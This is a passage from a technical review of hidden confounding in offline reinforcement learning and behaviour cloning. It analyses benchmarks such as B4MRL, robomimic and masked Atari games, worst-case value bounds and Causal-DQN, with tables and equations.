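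*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) covers some of the remaining cases with a weaker condition. It requires only that the difference an action makes to the reward stay the same across environments, while the overall level of reward may change. If the genetic variant raised the success rates of both drugs equally, a shift in its frequency would not change the difference between them. The new drug doesn't satisfy this condition, because its success rate is 0.5 higher than the standard drug's in patients with the variant and 0.5 lower in the others. In a partly simulated study of health interventions delivered by mobile phone, policies based on effect-invariant variables did better in new environments than policies that used all the available information.

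However, dropping variables can make predictions worse. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) study prediction when $P(u)$ changes but the relation of features and outcome to $u$ stays the same. They prove that invariant relationships are then not enough for good prediction, which requires relationships specific to each environment. They also discuss an earlier comparison on 16 real tabular datasets, in which models that used every recorded variable predicted better in new environments than models restricted to causal variables.

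This seems to conflict with the maze results, where policies that used every variable did very badly. The strength of the shift probably explains much of the difference. An imperfect predictor is worth keeping if its relationship to the outcome changes only a little between hospitals, but not if that relationship might reverse. Invariant policies also guard against the worst environment, while the tabular data comparison measured performance in environments that actually occurred.

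### Adapting after the move

If the best action depends on $u$ and its distribution has changed, the learner needs information from the new environment. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, a regression on pooled data predicted that an outcome would fall as a feature rose, although the outcome rose with the feature within every environment. Adding simple summaries of each environment's features, such as their mean and spread, corrected the direction of the predicted relationship. A hospital could compute these summaries before it had any outcomes. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about $u$, improved the predictions further.

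When the hidden variable is a context, a learner with memory can also correct a wrong starting belief during an episode. In the earlier game with two doors and an unreliable lamp, suppose door 1 has the reward in 80% of logged episodes but only 20% at deployment. The learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 on door 1 when the correct odds are 1 to 4, so it is off by a factor of 16. Each lamp signal is correct 70% of the time and changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so four more signals for door 2 than for door 1 are enough to outweigh the error. The learner must still treat its own choices as interventions, or it may keep reinforcing the mistake.

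Memory doesn't help when the hidden variable changes at every step. A learner that observes its rewards can still learn that the new drug now fails four times in five, but only by giving the drug to patients.

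## Telling confounding apart from other faults in the data

When a policy trained on a log performs badly, its score alone doesn't show which fault in the log caused this. Some researchers therefore create the fault themselves. They delete a variable that the demonstrator used from a simulated robot's complete log, then compare a policy trained on the remaining data with one trained on the complete log. This way they know exactly what is missing, which nobody knows for a hospital's records.

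### Deleting a variable on purpose

Linial and colleagues built a set of such tests, B4MRL (Benchmarks for Mechanistic Offline Reinforcement Learning), from D4RL's robot logs. Their main results concern HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. At each step its controller reads 17 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and sets the torque on six joints. The reward depends mainly on speed and balance. Four logs cover different levels of skill: runs by random agents, runs by a partly trained "medium" agent, that agent's training runs, and a "medium-expert" mixture of medium and expert runs.

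To create confounding, they set one of the 17 numbers to zero throughout a finished log. One version removes the rotation speed of the front foot, and another removes the body's vertical velocity. Two further versions keep every variable but add random noise to all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05, so the learner gets only noisy copies of the values the agent acted on.

The unconfounded logs, used for comparison, come from agents that never saw the deleted variable. These agents were chosen to be about as skilled as the medium agent.

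Confounding can return if such an agent gets its last three observations while the learner gets only the latest. The observations still include the body's height, so the agent can estimate the body's vertical velocity from three successive heights. Its actions then depend on that velocity, which the log omits and which affects the next state. The paper's results table groups these logs with the unconfounded ones, although its text correctly warns that they can be confounded.

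In all these tests, the hidden variable is part of the robot's physical state. It carries over from one step to the next and the robot's actions change it, so it is neither a context nor redrawn at every step.

Deleting a variable creates confounding only if the remaining variables don't account for its influence on the action and on the next state. Juliani and colleagues checked this on Hopper, a one-legged robot. For each variable, they tested whether it was still associated with the action once the other variables were fixed, and with the next state once the action was fixed too. They found both associations for every variable, and both were much stronger than when they replaced the variable with random noise. Such tests show that a variable influences both the action and the next state, but they don't measure how much bias results from deleting it.

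### Which methods lost the most

Linial and colleagues compared five methods that use the log. MOPO learns a model of the environment from the log and trains a policy on imagined steps inside it. It lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, b(s,a)$$

Here $b(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. HyMOPO, their own variant, starts from a simulator with an error in it (gravity is twice as strong as it should be) and uses the log to learn a correction:

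$$\hat s' = s'_{\text{sim}} + f(s,a)$$

HyMOPO was run with $\lambda = 0$, which removed its pessimism. H2O trains on both simulated and logged steps, and adjusts the values of simulated steps according to how much the simulator differs from the log.

TD3-BC and IQL learn only from the log and stay close to imitation. TD3-BC learns values but penalizes the policy for departing from the logged action. IQL estimates values using only logged actions, then imitates the better ones.

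The table shows the scores on the medium-expert log, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each score is an average over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was 14.5 for MOPO on the complete log and below 10 for every other score.

| Method | Complete log | Foot rotation deleted | Vertical velocity deleted | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 49.2 | 52.7 | 2.9 | −1.0 |
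| HyMOPO | 95.1 | 99.3 | 27.0 | 16.8 |
| H2O | 41.2 | 34.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| TD3-BC | 84.3 | 91.4 | 74.3 | 33.5 |
| IQL | 94.3 | 90.7 | 64.0 | 28.3 |

Deleting the foot's rotation did little harm. When the vertical velocity was deleted instead, scores were lower by 94% for MOPO and 73% for HyMOPO, but by only 29% for IQL and 19% for TD3-BC. The paper calls the two deletions low and high confounding, and concludes that hidden confounding can severely reduce these methods' performance.

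Imitation would limit the damage because it keeps the policy near the logged actions, which were good partly because the agent knew the vertical velocity. The policy keeps much of that benefit, even though it can't see the velocity and has to average over it. MOPO and HyMOPO instead search for actions that look good inside a learned model, so an error in the model can lead them far from anything the agent did.

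This protection doesn't extend to noise. With noise of 0.05, TD3-BC and IQL lost more than half their scores. Noise distorts all 17 variables at once, and an imitator needs accurate readings to match its current situation to one in the log.

### Was it confounding or missing information?

Deleting the vertical velocity also removes information a running robot needs, so any learner might do worse without it, even if the demonstrator never used it. The labels "low" and "high" don't separate this effect from confounding, because Linial and colleagues chose the variables by how much their absence hurt SAC, an algorithm that learns by trial in the simulator. SAC gathers its own data, so its drop in performance reflects only the missing information.

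The logs from random agents provide one check. If those agents acted at random, the deleted variable had no influence on their actions, and deleting it could not create confounding. Yet MOPO's score fell from 36.2 to 26.2 when the vertical velocity was deleted, and IQL's fell from 14.7 to 6.6.

The agents that never saw the variable provide a better check. The next table compares logs from agents of medium skill.

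| Method | Complete log | Velocity deleted, agent had used it | Velocity deleted, agent never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 66.1 | 29.4 | 0.7 |
| HyMOPO | 72.9 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| H2O | 51.0 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| TD3-BC | 48.3 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| IQL | 48.5 | 46.5 | 48.1 |

MOPO did worse on the log without confounding than on the confounded one, and HyMOPO lost about half of its score on both. Their collapse therefore isn't good evidence of confounding, because missing information and a model that makes errors without it are enough to explain the drop. TD3-BC and IQL scored 2 to 4 points lower when the agent that made the log had used the variable, as we would expect from confounding. But different agents made the two logs, and a gap that small could come from their different styles of running.

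Letting the blind agent remember three observations, which should reintroduce some confounding, made little difference to four of the five methods. With the vertical velocity deleted, MOPO scored 3.0, HyMOPO 32.0, TD3-BC 49.8 and IQL 48.1. The fifth, H2O, improved from 14.1 to 48.5.

The results with the medium-expert log are harder to explain without confounding. On complete data, HyMOPO scored higher with the medium-expert log than with the medium one (95.1 against 72.9). When the vertical velocity was hidden, it scored lower (27.0 against 35.2), even though the medium-expert log is twice as large and includes expert runs. Linial and colleagues take this as a sign of confounding. It might be, since an expert may rely more heavily on the hidden velocity. But expert runs also cover a narrower range of situations, which could explain the drop instead. A comparison with a log from an expert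 that never saw the velocity could distinguish the two explanations, but B4MRL has no such log.

### Deleting the same variable for an online learner

Comparing an offline learner with an online one is another way to separate confounding from missing information. Linial and colleagues removed each variable in turn, once from the simulator in which SAC learned online and once from the medium-expert log on which TD3-BC trained offline. Losing the body's height hurt TD3-BC badly, while losing its forward velocity hurt SAC. If missing information were the only problem, one might expect the same variables to matter most to both. They conclude that height is a strong confounder.

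The comparison rules out the simple explanation that some variables are more useful than others to every learner, but it leaves several effects mixed together. SAC can look for a way of running that doesn't need the missing variable, while TD3-BC is kept close to the behavior of an agent that used it. For that reason alone, TD3-BC could lose more performance, as the clone of the tail-light driver did, even if its value estimates were correct. SAC can also try any action, while TD3-BC can learn only from the situations in the log.

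The result also depends on the choice of online algorithm. SAC scored 83.3 without the foot's rotation and 64.0 without the vertical velocity, a difference of 19 points. TD3-BC lost 17 points on the medium-expert log, so if SAC is the standard, missing information could account for all of that loss. But TD3, the online algorithm that TD3-BC is built on, scored 47.8 without the foot's rotation and 62.8 without the vertical velocity. If TD3 is the standard, the vertical velocity was the less useful of the two, and missing information would account for none of TD3-BC's loss.

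B4MRL measures only final scores, but a simulator would let researchers measure confounding bias more directly. They could return the robot to moments in the log, choose actions without regard to the deleted variable, and compare the outcomes with those in the log for the same recorded state and action. The difference would be the confounding bias.

### Human operators and trained agents

B4MRL's demonstrators are all trained agents. A common test for human data is robomimic, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For each simulated task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control. For most tasks, six operators of varying skill together recorded another 300. The two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can into a bin,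 also have logs of an agent at many stages of its training.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Cloning with memory" uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. BCQ and CQL are offline RL methods. BCQ considers only actions similar to those in the log, and CQL is the conservative Q-learning described earlier. In Square, the robot puts a nut on a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them.

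| Task and demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, trained agent | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, trained agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one skilled person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one skilled person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Transport, one skilled person | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Square, six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
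| Transport, six people | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The rates are averages over three training runs. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result, so the rates overstate how well every method performs.

BCQ beat cloning on the machine logs but lost to it on nearly all the human ones. This could happen if people acted on hidden information that biased the value estimates. But offline RL can also fail on these tasks for other reasons, since CQL almost never succeeded on the machine log for the can task, where human intuition played no part.

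There is also a reason to expect little confounding in these human logs. An operator's plans and memories can affect the can only through the robot arm, and the log records both the arm's commands and the positions of the objects. A doctor's habit of favouring one drug likewise affects the outcome only through the logged action. But a patient's hidden condition affects survival directly, which is the concern with the intensive-care records discussed two sections later.

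The standard robomimic inputs omit the arm's velocity, which an operator can see and which affects where the arm goes next. Mandlekar and colleagues added the gripper's velocity in one experiment and the joints' positions and velocities in another. If leaving these out had confounded the log badly, restoring them should have helped. Instead, the success rate of policies trained on exact object positions fell by 49% to 88% relative to its previous value. This is only weak evidence against confounding, because those policies had memory and could already estimate velocity from past positions. The new inputs may also have encouraged causal confusion, since the arm's current velocity largely reflects its previous command.

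### What a benefit from memory means

Memory helped much more with human demonstrations than with machine ones. It added 4 to 5 points on the two machine logs and 54 points on Transport with one skilled operator. On Tool Hang, an assembly task, memory raised success from 20.0% to 67.3% when policies used camera images, but lowered it from 29.3% to 19.3% when they used exact object positions.

Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people don't act on the current observation alone. This is very plausible, but an operator's memory affects the outcome only through how they move the robot arm, so a policy performing better with memory isn't evidence of confounding.

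People may also react late. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured how well a policy could predict the operator's action from observations of different ages. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from about ten steps earlier was the best predictor, whereas the current observation should predict best if operators responded only to what was in front of them.

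Delay also helps explain the benefit of action chunking, a standard technique in which a policy predicts a series of actions and carries out several before observing again. Chunking often greatly improves clones of human operators. Lazzati and colleagues found that on Libero-90, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as one that used chunks. Allowing for delay was enough on these tasks, without modelling the multi-step plans often credited for chunking's benefit. In other settings, delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, because a chunked policy in effect combines many policies with different delays.

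Park and Levine reproduced the same symptoms without people, using the human-like scripts in their benchmark, OCBench. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. When the script drew a new plan at every step, so that old plans no longer influenced the actions, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The gap was also much smaller on older machine-made benchmarks, whose trajectories are less consistent from one moment to the next. Difficulties that look typical of human data can therefore appear without a hidden confounder.

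### Other reasons offline RL does badly on human data

Differences in operator skill affect how well cloning works, but they can't be the main reason that offline RL trails it. On Square, cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with demonstrations from the two best of the six operators and 22.0% with those from the two worst. With the best operators alone, BCQ succeeded only 32.0% of the time, and it also did worse than cloning on the logs from a single skilled person. An operator's skill isn't normally a confounder, since it affects the can only through the commands to the arm. It could become one if, say, the weaker operators were given harder starting positions that the log didn't record.

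People also solve the same task in different ways. If half of the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. On the six-person log for Transport, a policy that could output only one action per situation had a success rate 58% lower than that of a policy that could represent several. Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign that their trained policies kept several distinct options open. The two findings are compatible because the second describes the policies, not the people whose data they were trained on.

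Values are harder to learn from sparse rewards, and here the robot receives a reward only when it finishes the task. Mandlekar and colleagues gave offline RL an easier test. One operator started from 100 positions and, from each, once put the can in the bin and once deliberately threw it outside. A method that uses rewards should learn to copy the successes. Cloning, which ignores the rewards, succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL.

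This test is useful because it rules out several explanations for offline RL's poor results. There is one operator, so differences in skill between operators can't be the cause, and the log contains failures as well as successes. The operator's intention to succeed or fail is hidden, but it affects the outcome only through the arm, so it doesn't confound the effect of a single command. Memory may be part of the explanation, since IRIS, which combines memory with learned values, did best at 75.3%.

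Poor coverage probably explains much of the rest. A robot arm can be in so many positions that two demonstrations almost never pass through exactly the same one. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem by combining expert demonstrations with data that is easier to collect, such as failed attempts and aimless play. Each step gets a reward of 1 if it came from an expert and 0 otherwise. In principle, value learning should then find routes from unfamiliar positions back to ones where the expert's behaviour works.

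Standard offline RL mostly failed to find these routes. The learned values were reasonable for actions close to the data, but the policy's range of actions was too narrow to include those with high values. Huang and colleagues widened the range by making the policy behave similarly in similar situations. Robots then succeeded from many more starting positions, in simulation and in assembling real furniture. The change did not address hidden variables, so its success suggests that the problem was coverage.

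*Know Your Boundaries*, by Goo and Niekum (2022), supports the same view with robomimic's own human logs. Their method first trains a detailed clone $\hat\pi_b$ of the demonstrator. It then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action:

$$p(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat\pi_b(a \mid s) \ge \epsilon \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy chooses the highest-valued action among those the demonstrator might plausibly have taken. This version of offline RL set records at the time on Transport and Tool Hang, where BCQ and CQL had almost never succeeded. It does not correct for hidden variables, so confounding is unlikely to be the main reason for the earlier failures, although much of the success may have come from the clone of the demonstrator.

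### When offline RL beats cloning

Rewards should be worth something, and there are conditions under which they are. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the guarantees for the two approaches when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

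$$\text{cloning: } (C^\star - 1)H + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^\star |S| H}{N}} + \frac{C^\star |S| H}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of logged steps, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of an episode. The coverage measure $C^\star$, from the earlier guarantee for pessimism, equals 1 if the best policy produced the log and grows as the logged behavior differs more from that policy.

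With a perfect demonstrator, $C^\star = 1$ and the first term for cloning vanishes, and no method can then do better than cloning in the worst case. With an imperfect demonstrator, that term remains however large the log becomes, while both terms for offline RL shrink towards zero. Offline RL can also outperform cloning on near-expert data if only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot can approach a cup in many ways but has to grip it precisely. An offline RL learner can learn from rewards that most approaches are good enough, whereas a clone has to copy each one.

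Like that earlier guarantee, the bound for offline RL holds only if the log is unconfounded.

Kumar and colleagues used scripts to collect data on a robot task that involved closing one drawer, opening another and grasping an object. When trained on expert runs, behavior cloning succeeded 17.4% of the time and carefully tuned CQL 49.7%. CQL reached 90.3% when it trained on the same amount of noisier data, which included failed attempts. The script's mistakes helped here because they showed what other actions do.

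On human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand, neither method was clearly better. Tuned CQL did better at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at turning a pen (74.1% against 73.0%). Neither method ever succeeded at moving a ball to a target. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 5 to 9 points on the first three tasks, these differences are weak evidence that either method is better. Tuning mattered more than the choice of method, since CQL without tuning was behind on all three of those tasks.

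Park and Levine describe large-scale robot control in 2026 as based mainly on behaviour cloning and related imitation methods. For robots trained this way, biased value estimates matter less than the problem of copying a person who had information the robot lacks.

### Changing what the human can see

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) did the opposite of a deletion test. They hid part of the scene from the human demonstrators but kept it in the log. In one task, people steered a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole. Some saw the full camera images, while others saw them with the hole's shape masked and had to feel their way in. The training data contained the full images in both cases.

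Clones trained on square and star-shaped pegs then had to insert shapes that were not in their training data. Those trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded with a plus-shaped peg 20% of the time and with an ellipse 17%. With masked demonstrations, the rates were 100% and 96%. Adding moderate noise to the operators' images also worked well (96% and 79%), but the rates were 21% and 54% when the noise was so heavy that the operators failed four times in ten.

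Hidden confounding doesn't explain the difference, because in both cases the log contained everything the operators saw. Zisselman and colleagues attribute it to how the operators behaved. An operator who can see the hole goes straight in with a movement that suits only one shape, while an operator who can't see it has to search, which works for any shape. Their bound on the clone's shortfall includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much the demonstrator knows about the specific task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated.

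A similar result with computer mazes shows that the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. People who could see only their immediate surroundings took an average of 51.6 steps to finish, compared with 28.6 for people who could see the whole maze. Policies trained to imitate the fully informed players still did poorly in new mazes, even with enough extra demonstrations to match the total number of steps in the other group's data.

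These experiments make the comparisons in B4MRL harder to interpret. An agent that never sees a variable also learns to behave differently from one that does, and its behaviour may be easier or harder to learn from. A difference between learners trained on the two kinds of log therefore can't be attributed to confounding alone.

### Benchmarks with people and benchmarks without

| Data | Who chose the logged actions | Hidden confounding |
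|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | Trained agents | None, by construction |
| B4MRL | Trained agents | Added by deletion or noise |
| OCBench | Scripts | None, since the hidden plan acts only through the arm |
| robomimic, machine logs | Trained agents | Not measured, little reason to expect any |
| robomimic, human logs | People | Not measured, probably small |
| D4RL robot hand, human logs | People | Not measured |
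| Libero-90 | People | Not measured |
| Peg and maze demonstrations | People, some with a restricted view | Not from the masked information, which the log keeps |

None of these combines human demonstrators with a confounder that researchers introduced and can measure. The peg task could be adapted to do so by letting operators see the hole and masking it in the logged images. The hole's orientation would then be a confounder, because it affects both how the operator moves and whether a given movement succeeds. A second group of operators, who never saw the hole, would provide the unconfounded comparison. Because this group would have to search for the hole, researchers could train other clones on the unmasked images from both groups to estimate how much of the difference came from searching.

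## Learning from the worst case the data allow

An analyst who knows the lowest and highest possible reward can use the log to compute a range for the true value of each action, even without knowing how large the confounding bias is. A cautious learner can then choose the action whose lowest possible value is highest. This requires no causal diagram and no assumed limit on how strongly the hidden variable acts.

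### A bound from the range of rewards

Suppose a hospital gave treatment $a$ to every patient with the same chart. The demonstrator would have given $a$ to some of them anyway. Nothing changes for those patients, so their average reward is the logged one. The others would have received something else, and the log has no record of how they would have fared with $a$. With $r_a$ for the reward a patient would get from $a$,

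$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, do(a)] = P(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a] + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[r_a \mid s, \text{another action}]$$

The log determines everything on the right except the last average, which must lie between the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$ and the highest, $r_{\max}$. Replacing that average with $r_{\min}$ gives the lowest value of $a$ that fits the log, and replacing it with $r_{\max}$ gives the highest. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind around 1990.

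In the one-state example, rewards are 0 or 1. The demonstrator who follows its rule strictly gives the mild treatment $a_0$ to the two thirds of patients who look well and the aggressive treatment $a_1$ to the rest. The lowest value the data allow for $a_0$ is $\frac23 \cdot \frac13 + \frac13 \cdot 0 = 0.222$, and the highest is $\frac23 \cdot \frac13 + \frac13 \cdot 1 = 0.556$.

| | Share of the log | Logged rate | Lowest value | True value | Highest value |
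|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.556 |
| $a_1$ | 1/3 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.750 |

Both true values lie inside their ranges. But the worst-case learner compares the lower ends, 0.222 and 0.083, and picks $a_0$, the worse treatment. A learner that uses the logged rates without adjustment makes the same choice. On the log of 1,800 episodes, where the demonstrator breaks its rule 10% of the time, the ranges are 0.206 to 0.572 and 0.108 to 0.742, and the worst-case learner again picks $a_0$.

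When rewards are 0 or 1, the lowest value the data allow for an action is the share of all records that show both that action and a success. The worst-case learner therefore picks the action that appears most often in successful records, which gives common actions a large advantage.

### What the guarantee covers

Choosing by the worst case guarantees that the chosen action is worth at least the lowest value the data allow. Here the guaranteed success rate is 22%, and the learner achieves 28%. The method does not guarantee that the learner picks the best action or matches the demonstrator, who succeeds 31% of the time. A clone that mixes the two treatments at random would also do better than the worst-case choice, succeeding 32% of the time.

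These ranges can never prove that one action is better than another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest value of $a$ is at most $P(a \mid s)$, and the highest value of any other action $a'$ is at least $1 - P(a' \mid s)$, which is no smaller than $P(a \mid s)$. So the two ranges always overlap or touch, however large the log. In the earlier example of two worlds with the same log, $a_0$ has a range of 0.30 to 0.80 and $a_1$ has a range of 0.25 to 0.75. These ranges contain the true values from both worlds. The worst-case learner picks $a_0$, which is right in World 1 and wrong in World 2.

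The rule helps when confounding makes a rarely chosen action look better than it is. Suppose a surgeon reserves a new operation for the healthiest 10% of patients, of whom 95% recover, while 60% of the others recover after the standard operation. A learner that compares only the logged recovery rates would choose the new operation for everyone. The worst-case learner compares the worst-case recovery rates, 0.095 for the new operation and 0.54 for the standard one, and chooses the standard one. It would make the same choice even if 95% of all patients would recover after the new operation.

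The gap between an action's logged rate and its lowest value depends on the action's share of the records, so more data doesn't remove it as it does the penalty in ordinary pessimism. The gap disappears only if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, in which case the action can't depend on a hidden variable.

### The causal Bellman equation

Over several decisions, an action that the demonstrator didn't take might have led to the worst reward and also to the worst possible next state. Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, built both into the Bellman equation to bound the value of a given policy. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues adapted the result to the search for a good policy:

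$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\big] + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s''} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s'',a')\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary Bellman update on logged data, weighted by how often the demonstrator took the action. The second part covers the cases where the demonstrator took a different action, and assumes the lowest reward followed by a move to the worst state $s''$ in the environment.

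The range can widen quickly. In the earlier engine example, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the operator keeps the engine in half of the logged periods at each mileage. If the analyst knows only that rewards lie between $-0.5$ and 1, then before the analyst sees the log, any policy's value could be anywhere from $-5$ to 10. For the policy that keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, the log narrows this range to between $-1.75$ and 8.41. The true value is 5.34.

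Zhang and Bareinboim describe their bounds as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. Assumptions about how the environment works can narrow them a great deal. An analyst who knows the engine's rewards, and knows that a replacement always restores low mileage, needs to bound only the probability that a kept engine degrades. Based on the log, that probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the value is between 3.72 and 6.81.

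The equation also requires the environment to draw the hidden variable afresh at every step, as in the confounded Markov decision process. If the variable persists, the bound can fail. For example, a doctor might recognise which half of patients a treatment will cure and admit only them to a ward, where they all receive it and recover. Every logged patient on the ward received the treatment, so $P(a \mid s) = 1$ there, and the lower bound on the value of being on the ward is that of a certain cure. A policy that admitted and treated everyone would cure only half of them.

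### Causal-DQN

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes in images of a video game and estimates the value of every available action. Causal-DQN trains such a network on the causal Bellman equation:

1. The demonstrator plays with a view of the whole screen. The program stores what the learner may see of the screen, along with the action, the reward and the next masked screen.
2. The program draws a random batch of these stored steps.
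3. For the action that the demonstrator took, it sets the usual target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$.
4. For every other action, it sets the target to $r_{\min}$ plus the discounted value of the worst state it finds among randomly sampled ones.
5. It adjusts the network so that its estimates for all the actions move towards these targets.

The program never has to estimate $P(a \mid s)$. If the demonstrator moves up in 70% of the records of a state, 70% of the targets for "up" are ordinary and 30% are worst-case. Least squares averages these targets, which gives the weights in the equation.

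The version Li and colleagues ran also replaced some of the demonstrator's moves with random ones, so that every action had some chance of appearing, as their convergence proof requires. Data collection and training alternated, but the learner's choices never affected the data, so the method is effectively offline. The worst state in a random sample is usually not the worst of all states, so the network's estimates are only approximate lower bounds.

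### Twelve masked Atari games

Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator was a trained network with memory that saw the full screen in colour, while the learner saw four recent frames in greyscale with parts blanked out. The researchers chose these parts by looking for areas that influenced the demonstrator's choices but that a human player would not much need. They trained each method for a million steps, with five runs per game, and then tested it on the masked game.

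The table shows average scores in seven of the games. "DQN" is the ordinary algorithm trained on the same demonstrator's play.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent's paddle, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, its edges, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
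| ChopperCommand | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |
| KungFuMaster | Score, lives | 35,400 | 13,674 | 44,196 |

Across all twelve games, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's score and DQN averaged 0.10 times. Giving DQN a memory didn't help (0.09). Subtracting a random player's score from each score changes the averages only slightly, to about 1.08 for Causal-DQN and 0.14 for DQN. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, though by only about 1% in Pong and Qbert.

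In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and the final score runs from $-21$ to 21. According to Li and colleagues, the demonstrator tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't reach the ball. Shots to the centre therefore look better in the masked log than they are. Causal-DQN learned to track only the ball and its own paddle, and to hit the ball into the corners, where the game's built-in opponent can't return it.

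Confounding of that kind could make a player aim badly, but it doesn't explain a score of $-20.8$, which means losing almost every point. A player that returned every ball to the centre would do much better, so DQN must have failed to learn to return the ball at all.

### How close the bound comes to cloning

The causal Bellman equation contains a strong pull towards imitation. Let $F$ stand for the worst-case target, $r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s''} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s'',a')$, which is the same for every state and action. Let $G(s,a)$ be the amount by which the ordinary logged target exceeds $F$ on average. It is never negative, because no logged outcome can be worse than the worst case. The equation then becomes

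$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = F + P(a \mid s)\, G(s,a)$$

So the learner picks the action with the largest product $P(a \mid s)\,G(s,a)$. A clone that always takes the demonstrator's most common action maximizes $P(a \mid s)$ alone. If the demonstrator moves up in 60% of the records of a state and down in 30%, Causal-DQN moves down only if the logged results of moving down exceed the worst case by more than twice as much as those of moving up.

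In most frames of an Atari game, a single move probably changes the final score very little compared with the distance to the worst case. $G$ is then nearly the same for every action, and the learner does what the demonstrator usually did. A lower assumed $r_{\min}$ strengthens this effect, because it adds the same amount to every $G$ and so brings their ratios closer to 1.

An additional experiment with a second demonstrator, which was stronger in most of the games, fits this description. Causal-DQN's scores rose in seven games, and Li and colleagues take the overall improvement as a sign that the method scales with the demonstrator's skill, but an imitator's scores would rise too. Causal-DQN's average score relative to this demonstrator was 0.55, and it beat the demonstrator only in Gopher.

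In Boxing, Causal-DQN scored −16.9 when the mask covered the right half of the ring, where the second demonstrator fought, and the maximum of 100 when it covered the left half instead. In Asterix, the learner's score fell from 2,587 to 586, although the second demonstrator scored about 80 times as much as the first. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator's varied behaviour, which a policy that always takes the same action in a state can't represent well. Another possible reason is the bound, since a demonstrator that divides its choices among several good actions lowers $P(a \mid s)$ for each.

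With the first demonstrator, Causal-DQN outscored the player it learned from by 66% in RoadRunner and 34% in Gopher. In Gopher, the demonstrator chases the animal along its tunnel, while the learner, which can't see the tunnel, waits near the centre and reacts when the gopher digs out. The learner may have found better play through the rewards, but a clone might also have outscored the demonstrator. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen, in which case the mask alone might improve a clone. A clone that always takes the most common action also avoids the occasional mistakes of a demonstrator that chooses partly at random. A behaviour-cloning baseline would help to separate these explanations, but neither the paper nor its appendices include one.

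### Other reasons for DQN's failure

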